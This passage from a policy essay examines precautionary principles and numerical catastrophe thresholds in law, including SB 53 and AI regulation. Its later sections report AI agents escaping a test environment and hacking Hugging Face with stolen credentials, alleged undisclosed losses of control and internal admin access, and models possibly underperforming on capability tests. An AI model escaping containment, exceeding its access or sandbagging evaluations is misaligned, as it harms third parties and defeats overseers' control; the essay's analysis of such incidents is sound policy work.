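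Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible rules out fanciful cases. Officials can ignore a story in which a pesticide ban starts a nuclear war, because it has no scientific support. In other cases, acting and not acting both carry credible dangers. Spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth and might prevent the worst effects of climate change, but it could also weaken the monsoon rains that more than a billion people depend on for food. A ban on experiments with dangerous viruses might prevent a leak that starts a pandemic, or it might leave the world without a vaccine when a natural pandemic arrives.

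Peterson's rule fails here because it rules out both options. Maximin still selects an option, but a poor one. If the worst case is 3 million deaths with the ban and 2.9 million without it, maximin rules out the ban, even if scientists have good reason to think that a leak is the more likely of the two disasters. The philosopher Daniel Steel would forbid using a precautionary principle this way. In his version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, officials may not take a precaution if the same principle would also recommend against it, and they should choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass this test.

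A compromise is to consider the best outcome as well as the worst. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes that officials who cannot assign probabilities calculate

value = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome),

where α, a number from 0 to 1, expresses how pessimistic they want to be. If α is 1, this is simply maximin. Suppose that a new technology might produce a net gain of $50 billion or a net loss of $100 billion, and that a ban would produce neither. With α at 0.5, the technology is worth −$25 billion and officials should ban it. With α at 0.3, it is worth $5 billion and they should allow it. The answer changes at one third.

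Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, likes this method because politicians and the public can understand it. They have to decide which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be, instead of leaving these value judgements inside a technical model. The method also needs no threshold, since a worse outcome lowers the value gradually. But nobody can say which α is correct, so an official who already wants to ban or allow the technology can choose the α that produces that result, unless somebody else fixes it in advance.

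### Hartzell-Nichols's principle and Sunstein's position in 2024

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols thinks people should stop looking for a single precautionary principle and write separate ones for particular kinds of threat. The one she defends in *A Climate of Risk* applies only to catastrophes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle's eight conditions cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about a threat before they have to act, and what makes a precaution suitable.

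She also provides a procedure for applying it. Officials draw on every available source of information, assess how likely the harmful outcomes are in different scenarios, list the possible precautions and how well each would work, and name who is responsible for carrying them out. Unlike maximin, this procedure uses whatever officials know about likelihoods. Her threshold determines when precaution becomes a duty, but officials still have to work out which precaution suits each threat.

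Sunstein's 2024 position is close to this in practice, though he relies more on comparing costs. He wants officials to consider waiting for better information before they turn to maximin, but he warns that delay can itself kill people, as in a pandemic. They can also first use breakeven analysis to check whether a measure is worthwhile across the whole range of possible benefits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even without knowing which figure is most likely.

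If neither approach works, Sunstein thinks maximin makes the most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it does not require giving up a great deal. He adds that officials should consider the best cases, which may include "miracles" that a strict precaution would prevent.

He supports this with experiments in which people chose how to distribute income. Most preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, rather than maximise the average alone or follow Rawls's rule of doing the best for the worst off. Officials applying this approach to catastrophe would first protect society against outcomes below the threshold, and then compare the remaining options by their ordinary costs and benefits. The analogy is imperfect because a government can guarantee a minimum income but can rarely guarantee that no catastrophe will happen.

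Sunstein ends up favoring precaution more than his objections suggest. He considers "strong protective measures" reasonable if the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting is imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. If society takes too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is consistent with his warning about lost gains, because a measure can be strong without eliminating the worst case. For example, a government could require tests and secure storage for the most capable models and still let people use them.

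### The American rule on catastrophic consequences

United States environmental law used a threshold of catastrophe for almost forty years, but only to decide what officials had to write down. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases where important information was missing. An agency that could not obtain the information but wanted to go ahead had to include a "worst case analysis" in its study and say how probable the worst case was.

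The requirement led to disputes about how bad a case agencies had to imagine. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that a study of a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay. The Council replaced the requirement in 1986, complaining that it bred "endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies now had to evaluate reasonably foreseeable effects, including those with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis had to rest on credible scientific evidence, not pure conjecture.

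This wording is much like the International Law Commission's Article 2, which also covers low-probability disasters. An agency could ignore a remote chance of minor damage, but it had to consider a remote chance of catastrophe if scientists could explain how the catastrophe might happen. The Council did not define "catastrophic" or set a minimum number of deaths.

In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the change in a case about a ski resort and a herd of mule deer. It also held that the Act does not oblige agencies to choose the safest option, so an agency that had properly studied a possible catastrophe could still approve the project. The rule therefore did not require a catastrophe premium, let alone maximin. It drew officials' attention to possible catastrophes, which would help them apply Sunstein's weakest version, but it did not require them to multiply the loss by its probability.

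Agencies sometimes escaped even this duty. Farber reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental studies of nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. That is the opposite of precaution, because it makes uncertainty a reason not to discuss the worst outcome. One federal appeals court rejected this position in 2006, but another sided with the Commission in 2009.

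The rule is no longer in force. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a law firm's note, traces the repeal to a 2024 appeals court decision that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations, and to an executive order President Trump signed in January 2025. The Council published an interim rule in February 2025 removing all its regulations under the Act, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026.

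The Act itself remains, but agencies now work mainly from their own procedures, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. An agency can keep the clause on catastrophic consequences in its procedures, but no Council regulation requires it to. Whether officials must study an unlikely disaster may therefore depend on which agency approves the project.

### An international duty to regulate AI

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already requires states to act against the risk that AI causes human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reach this conclusion in five steps:

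1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but generally accept that the probability is above zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it extends beyond the environment to health and dangerous technologies.
3. Extinction would be serious and irreversible, so states may not use scientific doubt as a reason to wait.
4. Under the right to life, states must protect people from foreseeable threats, and human rights bodies apply this duty in a precautionary way.
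5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, including by private companies, which have no direct duties under human rights law.

The second step is the most disputed. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization agreement that lets states provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is insufficient. The European Union's courts also apply precaution to health and consumer safety. But particular groups of states accepted these rules for particular subjects, so a duty covering every dangerous technology does not automatically follow.

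Their footnotes cite strong authority for the opposite view. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it customary. Even Trouwborst, who believes that precaution is a duty under customary law, wrote in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment.

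Druzin and colleagues can also rely on the duty of due diligence, so their argument does not depend entirely on the status of the precautionary principle. The seabed chamber held that states breach this duty if they disregard "plausible indications of potential risks", and the International Court of Justice adopted the same idea in its 2025 climate opinion. But both dealt with environmental harm, so a court would still have to extend the reasoning to AI.

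The right to life offers a basis for precaution separate from environmental law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right, and the UN committee that monitors the Covenant has said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In 2018 the committee endorsed a precautionary approach, but only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Its interpretations carry weight with courts but do not bind states.

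The cases on the right to life give less support than they first seem to. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered threats to life that sea levels could pose in 10 to 15 years. In 2022 the committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture. But a majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders.

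They also cite a case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible, but in that case experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. The only doubt was when it might explode, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists at all. In other cases the same court has asked for a "real and immediate risk" to life. In 1997 it rejected a complaint by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that they were in specific and imminent danger.

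If a court accepted the duty, it would have to say what states must do. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, but they conclude from the European cases that states must keep assessing the risk, pass laws that deter threats to life, and regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. They also suggest that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and that states should not authorise a model until its possible harms are fully understood. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a treaty on the River Uruguay.

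The minimum duty is much easier to meet. A government that has commissioned a risk assessment and passed a law like California's SB 53 could claim to have done enough, since human rights courts let states choose how to meet their duties. Only a government that had done nothing would clearly be in breach.

Critics of AI regulation argue that its benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures but does not require their benefits to exceed their costs. They also cite Sunstein's 2005 book, in which he supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability is unknown. That is a fair reading of the book, but his 2024 article adds that officials should consider the costs of a precaution. The same question arises under the right to life, because Druzin and colleagues acknowledge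 that AI may help to control disease, and a ban that delayed a treatment could also lead to deaths.

The narrower claim that states may regulate is easier to defend. In a 2001 ruling on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a respected source. A government that restricted imports of an AI model because some leading researchers feared a disaster could defend itself with similar reasoning, but it would still have to meet its other trade obligations.

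The argument also depends less on extinction than its title suggests. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies from "serious or irreversible damage" upward, and the right to life protects each person. If the reasoning is correct, states must also guard against an AI system that might kill 51 people, or one. How much care they must take depends on the size of the possible harm, as it does for the reactor and the paper mill under the International Law Commission's articles.

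## Whether a numerical threshold can be applied before the harm occurs

When the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it knew of 170 deaths, all in China. Reported deaths worldwide passed 200,000, Sunstein's minimum, in late April. A government applying that threshold in January had to rely on a forecast, because waiting for the count would have delayed action by about three months.

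A forecast rarely consists of a single number. Suppose biologists think a leak from a certain laboratory would most likely kill nobody, but has a 9 per cent chance of killing 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of killing 500. The average is

(0.09 × 10) + (0.01 × 500) = 5.9 deaths.

If the threshold is 50 deaths, the leak's most likely and average death tolls are below it, but its worst-case toll is above it. Officials therefore can't tell whether the laboratory meets the threshold, even though they know exactly what the threshold is.

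### When a number is worth its cost

Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often people will use the law, because rules cost more to make but less to use. Suppose a legislature spends $2 million more on research and hearings to agree on a number than to write "serious", and the number saves $40,000 each time somebody has to work out whether the law applies. The savings would then cover the extra cost after 50 uses. A permit system with 1,000 applications a year would reach that point within three weeks, while a treaty clause that states invoke twice a century would take 2,500 years.

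People apply a precautionary threshold whenever they assess a danger, whether or not a disaster follows. If ten AI companies each send California a summary of their risk assessments every three months, they apply SB 53's definition at least 40 times a year. The rarity of catastrophes is therefore a weaker reason than it seems to define a threshold in words rather than numbers.

A numerical threshold may save little per use, though, because it doesn't make forecasting cheaper. If a thorough assessment costs $400,000 and nine-tenths of that goes into predicting what might happen, a threshold can save at most the remaining $40,000. Kaplow's case for rules is strongest where people can easily observe what the rule measures, such as the speed of a car, which they can't do with future deaths.

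Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. A numerical threshold can be simple, with a single figure for all casualties, or detailed, with different figures for deaths, injuries and long-term illness. Some complaints about a fifty-casualty threshold are therefore that it is too simple, and legislators could answer them with a more detailed rule, though this would take more work beforehand.

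### Probability and whose estimate counts

A threshold based on the number of casualties doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. Nuclear regulators in the United States, like aviation regulators, limit the probability instead. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes limits per reactor per year of one in 10,000 for damage to the reactor's core and one in a million for a large release of radiation. With about 94 reactors in operation, these limits would allow roughly one damaged core a century and one large release every 10,000 years. Because the limits don't include a death toll, an operator doesn't have to predict the wind direction or how many people will live nearby.

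British nuclear regulators rely more on a verbal standard than on numerical limits. Operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and must show that any further reduction would cost far too much for the safety gained. The regulator judges each site individually. Both countries have run nuclear power plants for decades, and both make the operator prove its case to a government body that can refuse a licence.

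Who makes the estimate can matter more than where the threshold is set. A company might put the chance of a mass-casualty accident at one in 50,000, an outside evaluator at one in 2,000 and a government scientist at one in 100. Even if all three agree that the accident would kill 300 people, a threshold of 50 deaths doesn't settle their disagreement about how likely it is. The company has the best information but also the strongest reason to be optimistic. The scientist has no financial interest in the answer but may never have seen the test results.

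Under SB 53, developers make the assessment themselves, and California's dispute with OpenAI shows why this worries officials. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also argues that nobody outside the company can know the risk of future harm because OpenAI has not been open about it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports.

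### Contribution, injuries and separate incidents

Anyone forecasting deaths also has to decide whom to attribute them to. Suppose a terrorist group has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack that kills 300 people, and an AI model's advice would raise that to 3 per cent. The attack would exceed a threshold of 50 deaths with or without the model. The state's lawyer could say that the model accounts for a third of the danger, while the company's lawyer could say that it adds one percentage point, or three expected deaths. Each could argue that SB 53's requirement of a "material" contribution supports their side.

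After an attack, investigators can read the group's messages and find out what it learned from the model. Before an attack, the company has to guess what the group already knows and whether it would find the missing step elsewhere. Proof is even harder if two companies' models each supply part of the plan, since neither company knows what the group got from the other's model.

The weight given to injuries varies widely. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, while Sunstein's definition gives it no weight. When the US Department of Transportation values safety measures, it counts a "serious" injury as 10.5 per cent of a death and a "critical" one as 59.3 per cent. On that scale, 51 serious injuries are equivalent to about five deaths.

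Then someone has to decide which harms to add together. SB 53 counts only harm from "a single incident". At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press, and their complaints include dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves. If 60 people died in different months after the same model gave each of them similar advice, most readers would see 60 incidents, none of which comes near the threshold. A company could argue this even if a single flaw in training caused all 60. (The deaths might also fall outside the Act's list of conduct.)

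Courts have found it hard to decide what counts as a single event, even when everyone knows what happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer, and American juries reached different answers for different insurers because their policies were worded differently.

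Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by specifying a period and a common cause, for example "deaths within five years from the same defect". Whoever applies the threshold must then prove the common cause, which is easier for a faulty valve than for an AI model that gives a slightly different answer every time.

### The price of a casualty

SB 53's two figures, 50 casualties and $1 billion, imply a rate of exchange:

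$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20 million per casualty.

The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, 51 deaths come to about $700 million, and $1 billion equals about 73 deaths. In dollar terms, the Act's threshold is therefore somewhat lower for deaths than for property damage. It is much lower for serious injuries, because 51 of them come to only about $73 million on the department's scale.

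Nothing suggests that legislators calculated the figure this way. The July 2025 draft used 100 casualties and the same $1 billion, which implied $10 million per casualty, less than the department's value. Legislators then halved the casualty figure and kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied value to $20 million per casualty. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, so it is not necessarily the right basis for deciding when a company must study a disaster.

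The comparison does reveal an odd result. The Act treats the two levels as alternatives and never adds them together, so a cyberattack that killed 45 people and destroyed $950 million of property would meet neither. At the department's value, the loss is nearly $1.6 billion. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and destroyed nothing would qualify. Legislators could avoid this by counting an incident as catastrophic if

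(casualties ÷ 50) + (damage ÷ $1 billion) > 1.

The first attack scores 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 and would clearly qualify. Companies would have to do one more calculation, but they already need both forecasts.

### Why past disasters are a poor guide to the worst case

Engineers often predict the worst case from experience, but this is less reliable for disaster losses, which are often heavy-tailed. This means that a few extreme events account for much of the total, and the next record may be many times the last one. Experience is a better guide for quantities such as height, where someone who has measured 1,000 adults will not be far wrong about the tallest person in the next 1,000.

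Hanson's figures for wars and terrorism, described earlier, show how large the difference can be. Suppose historians have records of 99 wars. If the underlying causes stay the same, the next war has a one-in-100 chance of being the deadliest so far. With his exponent of 0.41 for wars, a war that breaks the record has a 39 per cent chance of killing more than ten times as many people as the previous record. With his exponent of 1.4 for terrorist attacks, the equivalent chance is about 4 per cent. The world's population limits how many people either can kill, but that limit is far above the death toll of any war in history.

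The exponent is difficult to measure. Its standard error (the typical error from using a limited sample) is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. Suppose 25 industrial accidents each killed at least 50 people, and the estimated exponent is 1. The standard error is 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2, so the true exponent could easily be between 0.6 and 1.4. The table shows how this uncertainty affects a forecast for Sunstein's threshold, which is 4,000 times the 50-death minimum in this example.

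| True exponent | Chance that an accident killing at least 50 kills at least 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 145 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 110,000 |

The highest estimate is about 760 times the lowest, and 25 accidents are too few to determine which is right. With 400 accidents, the range would narrow to between 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 9,200. That would be good enough for many decisions, but few technologies cause 400 such accidents before they are regulated.

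Even that calculation assumes that the largest accidents follow the same pattern as smaller ones. They may not if, for example, a plant stores too little gas to kill 200,000 people, or an escaped pathogen spreads from person to person. Experts therefore have to study how such an accident would happen as well as how often accidents have happened.

Heavy tails make a low threshold easier to apply than a high one. An official judging whether a plant could kill 51 people can draw on many past accidents of that kind, but judging whether it could kill 200,000 means extrapolating far beyond nearly all of them. This helps explain why engineers and legislators favour low thresholds, though it has no bearing on which harms matter most.

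### Five events under the main definitions

The definitions can be compared on magnitude alone by applying them to four real events and one hypothetical one, whatever caused the harm. The tolls come from different kinds of source:

- After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, the state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas. In a 2006 court filing, Indian officials counted 558,125 injuries, about 3,900 of them severe and permanent. Other estimates of the deaths exceed 15,000.
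- The US Geological Survey puts the number of people killed or missing in the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami at 227,898.
- The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly. Countries have reported about 7 million deaths from the disease.
- In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody reported a death.
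- For a war between the United States and Russia, a 2022 study in *Nature Food* led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated more than 5 billion deaths, mostly from famine after soot blocked the sunlight.

| Event | "Disaster" in the 2016 draft articles | SB 53's figures | Sunstein's figure | A quarter of humanity | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Probably | Yes | No | No | No |
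| Indian Ocean tsunami | Yes | Yes | Yes, narrowly | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | No | No | No | No |
| Large nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, on this estimate |

Bhopal meets the threshold in the recent statutes but not Sunstein's. It also shows that people can sometimes apply a low threshold before the harm occurs. In 1982, engineers from Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, inspected it and warned that it could release toxic gas. Crowded neighbourhoods bordered the plant. An official with that report could reasonably have predicted more than 50 casualties, but would have had no basis for predicting 200,000 deaths.

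A death toll 13 per cent lower would have put the tsunami below Sunstein's minimum. In the first days, governments reported tens of thousands of dead, so even an official counting deaths after the event would at first have classified it wrongly.

Whether COVID-19 meets a numerical threshold can depend on which deaths are counted. Bostrom and Ćirković would clearly call 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses a global catastrophe. Reported COVID-19 deaths are below 10 million, but excess deaths are above it. The International Monetary Fund put the pandemic's economic cost at more than $10 trillion, which would meet the threshold whichever deaths are counted.

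The nuclear war would kill about 60 per cent of today's population. That is more than the quarter of humanity in the definition by Kemp and colleagues, but it leaves more than 3 billion people alive. The estimate depends on a climate model and assumptions about how much soot burning cities produce, which other scientists dispute. It could be too high by billions of deaths and the toll would still exceed Sunstein's figure.

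Legal scope gives very different results. SB 53 would not have applied to Bhopal, the tsunami or COVID-19, because no frontier model was involved, and it would apply to a nuclear war only if a model had materially contributed in one of the ways the law lists. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles would not cover Bhopal, because the gas stayed inside India, or the tsunami, because no human activity caused it. The Hugging Face intrusion involved the kind of model and conduct that SB 53 covers, but the harm was far too small.

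### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit

OpenAI was testing the agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. The Associated Press reports that the agents escaped to the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers.

State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The state therefore could not use SB 53 to enforce a duty to report the hack or to penalize the attack itself.

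On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that set no casualty threshold. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither of which uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a "considerable number" of people.

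SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so to use that ban the state would have had to connect the statements to a danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It does not have to show that connection under the Unfair Competition Law. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society, according to International Business Times UK. That potential harm includes attacks on power grids and hospitals (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

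The suit illustrates how a law written in words can be applied in ways that a numerical threshold cannot. California can ask a judge to apply its public nuisance law to AI agents, even though nobody had them in mind when the state wrote the law in the 1870s. A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before anyone is hurt.

The suit also illustrates Kaplow's objection to standards, because OpenAI may not learn what the law required until years after the tests. No court has yet ruled on either claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but events tend to look more foreseeable once they have happened. OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The penalty is also small,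 at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

### Regulating what people can observe instead

Legislators can avoid much of the forecasting by regulating something observable that tends to precede the harm. The American limit on reactor core damage is one example. A ban on possessing a certain toxin, or a duty to report every time an AI model breaks out of its test environment, would work the same way.

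After the intrusion, OpenAI itself proposed a test that could stand in for a numerical threshold. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the Act, was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to it. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet the proposed test, without anyone having to estimate how many people the agents might have killed.

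Stand-ins also have the advantage of occurring often enough to study. Worldwide, at least five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American limit of one per 10,000. The melted core at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but regulators learned a great deal from it. Similarly, OpenAI's 80 losses of control are a useful record of how often containment fails, while there have so far been no AI incidents with more than 50 casualties to study.

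A stand-in catches harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones. A model that enters an unlocked server and reads a lunch menu may trigger the same report as one that copies hospital records, and officials who receive hundreds of such reports might overlook a serious one. OpenAI's definition is also limited to systems that belong to somebody else. The state alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. That could be an equally serious warning, but this part of the proposal would not cover it.

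Companies can also deliberately stay below a threshold that uses computing power as a stand-in for danger. For example, a developer could stop training slightly short of SB 53's 10²⁶ operations. The Act makes this harder by including later fine-tuning and other modifications in the total, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. But if engineers find a way to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, it will fall below the threshold even if nobody was trying to avoid it. A test of capability, such as whether a model can plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, tracks the danger more closely. However, it costs more to run, and a model might perform worse in the test than it could outside.

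Stand-ins for harm also still require a forecast, but at an earlier stage. Someone has to decide that escapes and nerve agents are worth watching, and can only do so by thinking about the harm each might lead to. Experts do this once for a whole class of cases, which saves effort in the way Kaplow says rules can, and the resulting rule applies to something people can observe.

A trigger such as a model's escape from a test environment suits duties to report and to test, where a false alarm wastes some time, better than it suits a ban. The escape shows that a company's controls failed, but an official who wants to stop the model altogether also needs to know what it could do next, and so must still estimate how many people might be hurt.

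### Evidence that would help to choose

An experiment could show how much a numerical threshold reduces disagreement. Researchers could give 200 safety officials the same ten files on imaginary industrial plants and AI models, then ask half of them whether each could cause more than 50 casualties and the other half whether each could cause "catastrophic" harm. If the first group agreed much more often and finished sooner, the numerical threshold would be easier to apply. If both groups disagreed equally, the disagreement would come from the officials' forecasts.

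Forecasts of catastrophes are hard to check because catastrophes are rare. If ten companies each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one every year, researchers would wait about a century on average to see one. They could instead ask assessors for the probability of smaller events, such as an escape or a single injury, and check whether events rated 10 per cent likely happen about a tenth of the time. Poor forecasts of these events would be a strong reason not to rely on the same assessors for catastrophes, although good ones would not prove that they can forecast catastrophes.

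Regulators could also look for signs that companies are deliberately keeping their estimates from crossing the threshold. If many worst-case estimates were 45 to 50 casualties and hardly any were 51 to 55, it would be hard to believe this was a coincidence.

Many of the same developers must assess catastrophic risk in California, which defines it with a numerical threshold, and systemic risk in the European Union, which defines it in words. Researchers could compare which dangers the companies identify under each law, how much they spend on lawyers and how often officials dispute their assessments. The two laws differ in other ways, including their penalties, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

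All these studies need data that companies mostly hold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Act's current reporting rules did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, although such near misses are likely to be the only large body of evidence available before a catastrophe.
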